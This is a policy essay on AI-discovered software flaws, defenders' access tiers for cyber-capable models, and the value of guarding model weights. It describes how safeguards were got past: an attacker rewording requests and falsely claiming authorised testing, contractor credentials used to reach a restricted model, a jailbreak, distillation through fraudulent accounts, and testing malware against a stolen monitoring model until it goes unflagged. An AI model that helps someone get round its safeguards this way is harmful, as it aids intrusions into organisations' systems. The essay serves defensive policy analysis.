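People disagree more sharply about how dangerous AI-found flaws are. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, VulnCheck counts 14 (1.3%) that attackers have exploited. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI so far helps vulnerability research more than exploitation. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

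Two exploited flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1% of all flaws within a few months. At that rate, four or five of the 442 would be exploited on average, and two or fewer would be exploited by chance nearly one time in five. More importantly, successful defence would also produce a low rate of exploitation, because nobody exploits a serious flaw if Anthropic finds it, the maintainers fix it, and users install the fix.

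Google is more worried. Half of the flaws it thinks AI found let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. AI-found flaws are also much less likely to get Google's lowest risk rating (39% against 69%). But most of the difference is in the medium-risk category. The figures leave about 3% of each group above medium risk, and high-risk flaws make up more than half of what attackers exploit. Google attributes much of the pattern to researchers pointing their AI agents at important infrastructure. Mascellino notes that Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

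VulnCheck also reports that the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later. Zero Day Clock rightly declines to calculate such a ratio, because the growing number of organisations that issue CVE numbers inflates only the count of published flaws.

### Attackers without the model

All of this evidence is about attackers who, as far as anyone knows, didn't have Mythos Preview. Most of Mosk's exploitation data also come from before the end of August, when the weights of GLM-5.3, a comparable model, became free to download. For the question of stolen weights, this is a bigger limitation than the small samples, because a theft would give attackers the model, and more data from the same period couldn't show what would happen then.

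Suppose defenders use the model to fix 1,000 flaws. Attackers without the model would have found 10 of these, and a thief running it would have found 600. (The numbers are invented.) The fixes would take 600 flaws away from the thief but only 10 from ordinary attackers, too few to noticeably change the number of zero-days. The flat number of zero-days in Mosk's data is therefore weak evidence against the claim that patching lowers the value of stolen weights.

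Until defenders fix the 1,000 flaws, though, the thief can use 600 of them, while everyone else can use 10. Mosk's finding that attackers weren't using the extra flaws is only partly reassuring, because it also means that the model could find hundreds of flaws a month, many of them high-impact, that existing attackers had missed or ignored.

A theft could also change what happens after flaws are published. Among the flaws that Glasswing firms published in the launch window, Mosk found only five that attackers first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure. If that number was low because exploits take attackers time to write, it would rise once a thief had a model that can turn a patch into a working exploit within hours. The extra disclosures that did no visible harm in 2026 would then give the thief more patches to work from. Mosk writes in the conclusion that once attackers have comparable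 models, the outcome depends on the relative capabilities of the two sides.

Attackers have begun to use AI to develop exploits, even without the best models. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals developing a working zero-day exploit with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source system administration tool, and the group planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the vendor, which patched the flaw. This was arguably another case of defenders pre-empting an attack, though mistakes in the criminals' code would probably have hampered it anyway. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing a shift towards autonomous attacks.

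Criminals who attack thousands of machines get noticed, and the flaws they use are added to catalogues of exploited flaws. If a state steals a model and uses each flaw it finds against only two or three carefully chosen targets, those flaws may not be counted for years.

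## Which defenders have the tools and which do not

Thieves can choose whom to attack, so a high average level of protection may not hinder them much. In a hypothetical example, a criminal with a stolen model has ten possible victims. Nine are large firms, where a successful attack is worth 10 to the criminal but only 5% of attacks succeed. The tenth is a regional hospital, where a successful attack is worth only 5 but 80% succeed. The expected value of an attack is therefore 0.5 at a firm and 4 at the hospital. If better tools cut the success rate at the firms from 5% to 1%, the average success rate across all ten victims falls from 12.5% to 8.9%, but the criminal's best option is still the hospital, where the expected value remains 4.

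A ransomware gang can pick the easiest victim, but a spy agency that wants one ministry's files can't switch to an easier target, such as a hospital. It may still be able to get in through a supplier with weaker defences.

Defenders fall behind for four main reasons. They may lack permission to use a strong model, the money and computing power to run it, or the staff to act on the results. They may also depend on code that nobody maintains or that only its owner can read.

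### Permission to use the strongest models

In April 2026, about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 more in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications services. NATO and the EU agency ENISA also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic chose organisations by their reach and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the roughly 200 organisations with access were at most about one in a thousand of that group.

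In August, Anthropic began giving more defenders the results of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. It started working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, and business customers could use the model to scan their code through Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert.

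Since October, vetted users have also been able to apply for direct access in three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
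| Intended users | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bounty hunters, researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams that mainly simulate attacks | Teams authorised to test critical systems |
| Open to individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify other organisations for that tier, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and some evidence of recent work.

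The Hacker News reports that, without special access, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 tasks in a cybersecurity test at the first prompt. They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. A hospital with Defense Access can therefore check whether a reported flaw is real, but it mostly can't have the model attack its network the way a stolen copy would.

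Many organisations couldn't meet even the requirements for Defense Access. It requires multi-factor login and new API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December logins must also resist phishing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication. The requirements make sense, because an intruder in a vetted account would get a model with fewer safeguards. But they keep out many of the organisations that most need to improve their security.

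Industrial systems got their own programme in October, with 11 firms taking part, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Dragos, which sells protection for such systems and has joined Glasswing, says that most AI flaw-finding has been built and tested on ordinary IT systems, and that industrial software stays in service much longer.

### OpenAI's tiers

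OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admitted individuals from the start. The program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to users with the highest level of verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this group with Anthropic's much smaller one.

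According to OpenAI, the programme is now part of Daybreak and has two tiers, both of which require approval. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is meant for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that carry out authorised attacks or advanced vulnerability research. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

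OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, for users who have only Blue. So an open-source maintainer working alone can get Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic with fewer cyber safeguards, but can't apply for the same on Astra.

Neither company's entry tier allows much work that resembles an attack. In OpenAI's August tests, reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The Blue version answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, answered 95%. Axios says Blue removes the model's system-level guardrails. If so, the model probably learned most of these refusals in training, and a thief would have to train them out of the weights.

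### What defenders can do without approval

Much defensive work needs no approval. Anthropic's public models will review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. OpenAI's standard safeguards also allow threat modeling, which means working out how somebody might attack a system.

Anthropic's safeguards may block a user who tries to validate an exploit. A small software company can find a suspicious line of code with a public model and fix it, but may struggle to tell whether an attacker could exploit it. Claude Security partly solves this problem by rating each finding. A company that has an Enterprise plan and its own source code can now use a Mythos-class model to look for flaws without special approval.

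Between April and August, only Anthropic's partners could use such a model for this work. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described access to models as a new competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure.

### Money and computing power

The price of searching code has fallen quickly. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic said partners who had used up their free credits would pay $25 per million tokens read by Mythos Preview and $125 per million written. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much. The file-by-file search that found the phpIPAM flaw used 120 million tokens on a local model. If nearly all of those tokens were read rather than written, the same search would have cost about $3,000 with Mythos Preview and about $960 with Mythos 5.2. A hospital could probably afford to search one program at either price,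 but it may run hundreds, and a state can spend weeks searching any one of them.

The largest subsidy comes from OpenAI, whose *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services. Spread over 100,000 organisations, that would be $10,000 each, enough for a lot of scanning but little of a security specialist's time. Critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can express interest in credits, but according to the form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, this guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

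### Organisations that lag behind

Murphy and Stone call organisations that underinvest in security "trailing-edge". These organisations depend on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes late. In the UK survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

Their argument starts from the idea that most such organisations have been safe because attackers were short of skilled people. There were always more vulnerable companies than anyone had time to attack. Suppose a small manufacturer is worth $20,000 to a criminal and an attack has a 10% chance of success, so the attack is worth $2,000 on average. If it needs $10,000 of skilled labour, nobody attacks. If a model can do the work for $200, the manufacturer becomes a target, although nothing about its security has changed.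 (These numbers are invented.)

AI also helps attackers write exploits faster and search the internet for machines that have a published flaw. An organisation that already patches more slowly than the best companies then has to patch faster than those companies do today. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attacks harder to trace, because investigators often identify attackers by their habits and reused tools. Fear of arrest would then deter fewer people.

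The 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, shows why having a fix isn't enough. In March, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. The US government warned Equifax, which told its staff and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Chinese state hackers broke in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in how Equifax managed patches and recommended an accurate inventory of its systems.

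A better flaw-finding model wouldn't have helped Equifax, because the company already knew about the flaw. Murphy and Stone think that AI which keeps track of an organisation's machines and software could have found the forgotten application. But every company's systems are different, so somebody has to connect the tool to them and pay to keep it running. Waiting until after an attack to hire specialists is risky, because if attacks increase everywhere at once, many companies will be trying to hire the same few people.

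Murphy and Stone assume, without defending either assumption, that AI will keep improving and that criminals will get models that are willing to write exploits or can be tricked into it. Both assumptions looked more debatable in August 2025 than they do now, when anyone can download GLM-5.3 and get past its safeguards with simple tricks. Their claim that attackers lacked labour rather than targets also fits the evidence that attackers leave most critical flaws unexploited. Their prediction of a surge in attacks on weak organisations is harder to check, because counts of exploited flaws don't measure how many organisations attackers broke into.

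This argument does not depend on stolen weights, because a criminal with a free model can also break into an organisation that leaves known flaws unpatched for months.

Organisations without enough staff can hire a security firm, but a firm's approval for Anthropic's programme doesn't automatically cover work for clients. The firm has to apply separately for each service, and its own staff must operate the model and review the results before the customer sees them. This suits an organisation that couldn't interpret the raw findings itself, although someone still has to fix the flaws.

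### Code that few people can check

Some code goes unchecked even when its users have full access to the models. In their Schneier on Security essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably worst on medical devices, industrial controllers and custom banking software. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up for the model's weakness. Schneier and Lie doubt that 50 companies can match the expertise of the whole research community, and they want Anthropic to give access to specialists such as control-systems engineers.

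A reader objected in the comments that software in these fields is typically so insecure that finding its flaws may not require a model like Mythos. That seems likely for many cheap devices, but less so for a bank's custom payment system, which may have had years of careful human testing.

The outside researchers who moved to less-searched software after Glasswing can't easily help when only the owner has the source code. Keeping the code private also hinders someone using a stolen model, because models find fewer flaws in compiled programs than in source code, but the code may not stay private. Murphy and Stone mention a hacking group, Midnight Blizzard, that got into private code repositories.

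Abandoned software is even harder to defend. OpenSSL's maintainers had a simple fix for the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, but the library was also inside products such as industrial controllers and firewalls. Those products' makers took weeks to pass on the fix, and products whose makers had gone out of business never got it.

### Countries without reliable access

Chinese and Russian firms couldn't join Glasswing. Just Security points out that they would stay exposed once models like Glasswing's reached attackers, unless they bought more software from companies that had access. The exclusion has mattered less for Chinese firms since August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, but they still can't use the newest American models. The exclusion also gives the Chinese and Russian governments a defensive reason to steal one, because they could use it to find flaws in domestic software as well as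 ways into foreign software.

Allies of the United States have access to these tools but can lose it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. By late August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to business customers.

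A short interruption doesn't undo fixes that defenders have already installed. It does more harm to a defender who is responding to an attack or about to release new code. The US government also influences access in less drastic ways. It helps review applications for Specialized Access, and Just Security noted reports that the administration had opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing.

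Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that few countries can secure access to AI tools by training their own frontier models. The cost of the most advanced models multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, pool resources with neighbours, train specialists and keep improving basic security. Countries could also keep open-weight models as a backup, though Woodward and Rogoyski consider this option more politically exposed than people assume.

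Such a backup would keep working during a dispute with the US government. But if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, a country relying on them would have about the same tools as attackers who download the same models, and worse tools than a thief with the newest weights. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings.

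### Can fixes upstream protect everyone else?

Most people will never scan software with Mythos 5.2, and they may not need to. When Microsoft fixes Windows or the Linux kernel's maintainers fix Linux, other organisations get the fix through ordinary updates. These upstream fixes, so called because they come from the people who make the software, are the best reply to the complaint that only 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose many of the June partners because other organisations around the world depend on their code, and Murphy and Stone agree that lagging organisations benefit once those fixes arrive.

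A hospital with no access to an advanced model might run a widely scanned operating system and an appointment program that a contractor wrote for it ten years ago. Patients reach the appointment program through a web page. If the hospital's computers install updates automatically, they are protected from most of the operating-system flaws that the maker has fixed, including ones a thief's model could find.

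The appointment program gets none of this protection, because no other organisation uses it. Suppose the upstream fixes cut the thief's chance of getting in through the operating system from 60% to 5%, while the chance of getting in through the appointment program stays at 50%. If the two chances are independent, the overall risk falls from 80% to about 53%. If the hospital then has the appointment program scanned and repaired, cutting that chance to 10%, the overall risk falls to about 15%. Repairing the appointment program without the upstream fixes would have left the overall risk at 64%.

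Upstream fixes also limit the damage a thief can do after breaking into the appointment program. The thief may need an operating-system flaw to take over the whole server, and those flaws are now scarcer. But if the program can read patient records, the thief can steal them without taking over the server.

The hospital's MRI machine may run an older version of the same operating system, but each fix has to come through the manufacturer, which may no longer support that machine.

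The hospital can repair the appointment program only if it has the source code and someone who can change it. As an infrastructure operator, it could apply for Defense Access, or it could hire a security firm approved to serve clients. Neither option will produce a proper fix if the contractor kept the code and has since closed. The hospital could instead move its appointments to an online service whose provider has the model and the staff to use it.

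Just Security expects many under-resourced organisations to do this, which would make a few large companies responsible for their security. A thief would then find it much harder to break into any one hospital's appointment system, but a single flaw in the shared service could expose hundreds of hospitals at once.

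## Whether wide defensive access weakens the case for guarding the weights

A developer can let thousands of defenders use a model without releasing its weights. The argument against putting much effort into guarding the weights is that such wide access makes their secrecy nearly worthless. Attackers will gain access through stolen or fraudulent accounts, and those who can't will use a rival's model that is about as good. By then, defenders will also have fixed many of the flaws the model can find. A thief who copies the weights would therefore gain little that other attackers lack, and the effort of guarding them would be better spent on patching.

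### Uren's argument and the Five Eyes statement

Uren comes closest to this position, though his June 2026 article is about access in general, not theft. He first cites how soon free models follow the leading ones. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 came out in late January, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found it competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks, but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

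Uren also cites the man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies and falsely told the models that he was carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by wording the request less aggressively and insisting that he had permission. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from authorised testing without knowing what the user intends. He wants governments to prepare for everyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

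One half of this argument has become stronger since June, because GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap in exploit writing within two months. The other half has become weaker because safeguards are stricter, as suggested by a test in which Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task. An unvetted user who claims to have permission therefore probably gets less help than before.

Uren was responding to NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a call to action that the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued four days earlier. He reads it as an admission that nobody can keep these abilities from malicious users any longer, but the statement doesn't go that far. The agency heads warned business leaders that AI would transform attack and defence within months. They urged them to disconnect systems that don't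 need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten logins and permissions, rehearse for break-ins, and use AI in their own defence.

The agency heads didn't call limits on access futile, and they didn't mention weights. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because they were writing to executives who can patch a server but have no say in how Anthropic stores a model. A later warning from two of the agencies is more informative. In September, the NSA and CISA joined the FBI in publicly warning about Chinese companies that were extracting abilities from American models. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought containment was hopeless.

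### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Attackers don't have to wait for a free model if they can get into a restricted one. A group of outsiders who met in a private online forum did this on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access two weeks later, based on documents and an anonymous source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's credentials and details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to locate the model.

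The group was able to use the model through a vendor's systems. None of the reports mentions stolen weights, and Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The incident supports the counterargument in one respect, since a contractor's login and a good guess were enough to get around the restricted release on its first day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His claim about China may be right, but it is a guess, and a contractor's login isn't evidence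 for it.

The incident also shows what the weights would have added. The group used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks, as The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also reports, and reportedly avoided hacking so that nobody would detect them. The fear of losing access kept them from using the ability that made the model dangerous, and people with their own copy would not have had that fear. However, this deterrent works best on hobbyists who want to keep playing with the model, and a criminal might gladly lose an account for one successful break-in.

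Logs also help only if somebody reads them in time. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, and Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised use, which suggests it learned of the problem from someone outside the company.

Lindner's point about numbers applies much less to the weights. Wider access can make a leaked account almost certain without making a leak of the weights much more likely. Suppose 5,000 people can log in to a model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them does is 99%. If only 50 people can copy the weights, and each is equally careless, the chance is about 5%. These numbers are invented, and thieves can attack machines as well as people.

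However, wider access can mean more copies of the weights to guard. A developer that serves many more customers may have to put copies on more machines in more data centres. IAPS wants Congress to help improve security at the companies that operate those data centres, as well as at the AI developers. Foreign governments that want to run a model on hardware they control would also need a copy.

### How much an account is worth compared with the weights

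An account obtained by deceit and a stolen copy run the same model, but they differ in ways that matter to an attacker:

| | Account obtained by deceit | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Screen every request, but some users get past them | The thief leaves them out and trains away the learned refusals |
| Logs | The developer has them and may notice the attack | The developer has none |
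| Cut-off | Possible as soon as the developer notices | Impossible |
| Volume | Depends on how many accounts the attacker can keep open | Depends on the thief's hardware |
| Retraining | The attacker can train another model on the answers | The thief can train the model itself |
| Privacy of targets | Details of the target pass through the developer's servers | Details of the target stay with the thief |

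Filters are the weakest of the developer's controls. The Stimson Center recounts that in June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. This prompted the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. That step was drastic and very disruptive for honest users, but it was possible, whereas no government can order a thief's copy switched off.

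For a spy agency, keeping its targets secret may matter more than anything else in the table. An agency that searches a foreign ministry's software for flaws through an American company's servers reveals to that company which ministry it is interested in. A ransomware gang has less to lose from revealing its targets, especially if it uses a false name and attacks within hours.

The entry on retraining best supports the counterargument. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. MeriTalk reports that the September warning named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the three agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes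 how they spread the requests over many accounts and platforms.

Fox News reports that Anthropic had earlier accused three of the six of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary customers. Anthropic also argued that a model built from such exchanges is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An attacker who starts with only API access can therefore end up with a model whose use no developer can filter, log or cut off.

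Z.ai, one of the six, made GLM-5.3. The accusation doesn't establish how much of the model's hacking skill came from American models, because Z.ai also trained it by having it practise finding flaws. Still, wide API access probably helps open-weight models catch up, which shortens the time stolen weights stay valuable. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls distillation "profoundly difficult to stop".

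Attempts to stop distillation can also annoy the people that wide access is meant to serve. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's system passed requests that looked like distillation to an older model without telling users. AI researchers objected that the company was misleading its users, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible within two days.

Distillation is slower than theft and usually gives an incomplete copy. Fraudulent accounts are also a cumbersome way to hack on a large scale. Assuming, as a guess, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to 16 billion tokens. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated company network, so all 24,000 accounts would have covered about 160 attempts at that limit. That is more than an attacker with three or four targets needs, but a state that wants to search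 hundreds of products for flaws, week after week, would find its own copy much more convenient.

### Why supporters of wide access also want the weights guarded

People who study how to give AI to defenders mostly think it can succeed only if the weights are guarded. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed "differential access", shaping who gets AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. According to IAPS's summary, developers should promote low-risk abilities as widely as possible and distribute medium-risk ones in a controlled way that puts certain defenders first. The report came out almost a year before Project Glasswing, which closely resembles one of its ideas.

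In 2026 Ee and Kraprayoon complained that the debate had narrowed to who gets early access. They focus on the size of defenders' lead over attackers. That lead can be widened by keeping dangerous abilities from attackers, or by getting working tools to hospitals, utilities and port authorities, along with the people and money to use them. They compare restricted release to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time, but that time is wasted if nobody makes and distributes a vaccine. They admit that restricted release also delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

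Anthropic took a similar position in May. It wanted as many organisations as possible to improve their defences, and planned a general release once it had much stronger safeguards. It also warned that if anyone released a similar model without such safeguards, exploiting flawed software would soon become far cheaper and easier for almost anyone. A stolen copy is a model without those safeguards, so the warning also applies to a thief who sells or publishes it, though less to a spy agency that keeps the copy to itself.

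IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose some strategic value if automated search spreads widely, because more people will find the same ones. The same paper still recommends better protection for the weights, along with a version of Glasswing for industrial systems and public money for open-source security. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino put protecting the weights first among their ten recommendations to the White House. They propose technical standards for high-security data centres, a small trial of running models under such conditions, and help from the NSA in detecting threats.

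In the game-theory model by Landolt and colleagues, a defender with Mythos Preview loses 13.22 units over 48 weeks if the attacker also has it, counting damage and a small penalty for each action. The defender loses 9.47 units if the attacker has only Opus 4.6 throughout. Keeping the attacker on the weaker model therefore reduces the loss by 3.75 units, and a 24-week head start achieves 3.48 units, or 93%, of that reduction.

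In this model, nearly all the benefit of keeping Mythos Preview from attackers comes in the first half-year. This fits Uren's view that restriction can't matter for long, but it also means a theft in the first weeks would be very damaging. The model probably understates the value of a longer lead, since it includes only two flaws and assumes nobody writes new code.

Wide defensive use may even make the weights more attractive to steal. Many organisations now use AI to sort security alerts and check code. A thief with a private copy of the model behind such a tool could test malicious code on it and revise the code until the model no longer flagged it. An attacker with an account could try the same, but the developer might notice. No published measurement shows how well this works against real security products, so the danger is unproven, though still a reason for caution.

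AI companies pay most of the cost of guarding weights, while software makers, their customers and governments pay for patching. This weakens the Stimson Center's argument that restricting access draws money away from resilience. Stimson points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, but CISA wouldn't get that money back if Anthropic spent less on securing its models. Stimson also argues that restrictions draw attention away from resilience, and the two do compete for politicians' attention. But its main targets are export controls, gated releases and heavy guardrails, and a government could drop all of these without making the weights less secure.

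### What follows for access and what follows for the weights

Arguments like Uren's can lead people to conclude that more defenders should have access, that guarding weights matters less for cybersecurity, or that guarding weights doesn't matter at all. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, but people who accept one often accept the next without it.

Commentators widely agree that more defenders should have access, including R Street Institute, Stimson, IAPS and Anthropic. They disagree about how fast to widen it and whom to trust. R Street Institute argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for the best tools, and that attackers will continue whether or not American companies delay public access. When Bruce Schneier and David Lie called for more access for academic researchers, a reader of Schneier on Security asked how much abuse would grow once professors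 were sharing the model with their graduate students.

Developers can avoid some of that risk by giving people a finished tool instead of the model. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for this kind of work, and cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automatic tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital equipment and networks. A water utility could use such a tool to fix its flaws, and an intruder who stole the utility's login would get something much less capable than a general-purpose hacking AI.

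Whether guarding weights matters less for cybersecurity depends mostly on the age of the model.

### How the case changes as a model ages

Suppose a model can find 100 equally valuable flaws in a target's software. On the day its training ends, the best free model can find 40 of them, and three months into a restricted release a newer free model can find 50. Later a free model finds all 100. Suppose also that by the three-month point, defenders have fixed 20 of the 50 flaws that only the restricted model can find if few of them have access, and 35 if many do. The table shows what a theft would add to an attacker's stock at each stage:

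| | Just trained | Three months into restricted release | Matched by a free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few defenders have access | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Many defenders have access | 60 | 15 | 0 |

In this example, wider access halves the value of the theft in the middle stage and makes no difference in the other two. On the day training ends, nobody outside the company has used the model, so nobody has fixed anything with it. Once a free model is just as good, the thief gains nothing from the stolen weights, even if nobody has patched any flaws.

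The stage before release can last weeks. According to IAPS, Mythos Preview was ready for use inside Anthropic in late February, about six weeks before it was announced. Mosk notes that many launch partners had been using it for several weeks by the time of the announcement, so Anthropic had sole access for a shorter period. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two security mistakes Anthropic made before the announcement. In March, a wrongly configured website system revealed the model's existence, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither mistake involved weights, but both happened when a theft would have done the most harm.

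The usual standard for the security of model weights is a 2024 RAND report. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five levels of security. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 would probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 might plausibly stop most of their top-priority ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3.

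If that estimate is right, a determined state may still get the weights, but guarding them is very valuable because it keeps out criminals, and a state that steals a model has good reason not to share it. Weak security also strengthens the case for giving defenders early access, since they may have less time than the developer thinks. In June the Trump administration ordered federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Unless trusted defenders can use a model during the screening, each such delay lengthens the period in which only a thief could benefit from it.

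Widening defenders' access does the most to reduce the value of stolen weights during a restricted release, but only as fast as people fix the flaws they find. After three months, the weights might therefore have lost most of their value for attacking browsers, which their makers fix quickly, but hardly any for attacking neglected open-source software, where most of Anthropic's reports still had no patch in November.

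An open-weight model may catch up in some skills but not others. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits but was weaker at long attacks, so in September a thief who wanted a model to run whole intrusions would still have had some reason to steal Mythos Preview.

A company may also store versions of a model that are more dangerous than the public one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes copies without built-in refusals, which staff use for testing, and copies that researchers have trained to be as dangerous as possible. It argues that companies should keep an inventory of these models and, by default, give stronger protection to any that are riskier than their best public model. Under this policy, a company could relax its protection of an old model once free ones had matched it, and concentrate on the newest models and the most dangerous copies.

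### Reasons that have nothing to do with software flaws

Model weights would still need guarding even if defenders could fix every flaw a stolen model would find, because a thief would also get everything else the model can do.

Hacking ability is unusual because it is directly useful for defence as well as attack. Just Security points out that defenders can use a model to find and patch flaws almost as readily as attackers can use it to break in, and that other dangers may need a different response. Biology is the obvious example, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in spring 2026, considered a jump in biological abilities comparable to Mythos plausible within six to twelve months. Detecting an outbreak and producing countermeasures take much longer than shipping a browser update, so giving the model to thousands of honest biologists wouldn't protect people from a misused copy in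 the same way.

Rosen and Covino add that a thief could use stolen weights and research secrets to reproduce American AI systems, shorten its own research, or look for weaknesses in models that companies and governments rely on. A foreign laboratory might want them for these reasons even if it had no interest in hacking.

Guarding the weights won't keep all of a model's capabilities from rivals. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that the know-how behind a model is spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. A rival that learns enough can train a comparable model without stealing the weights, but it has to pay for the training and wait for it to finish. That delay gives defenders time they need to find and fix flaws.

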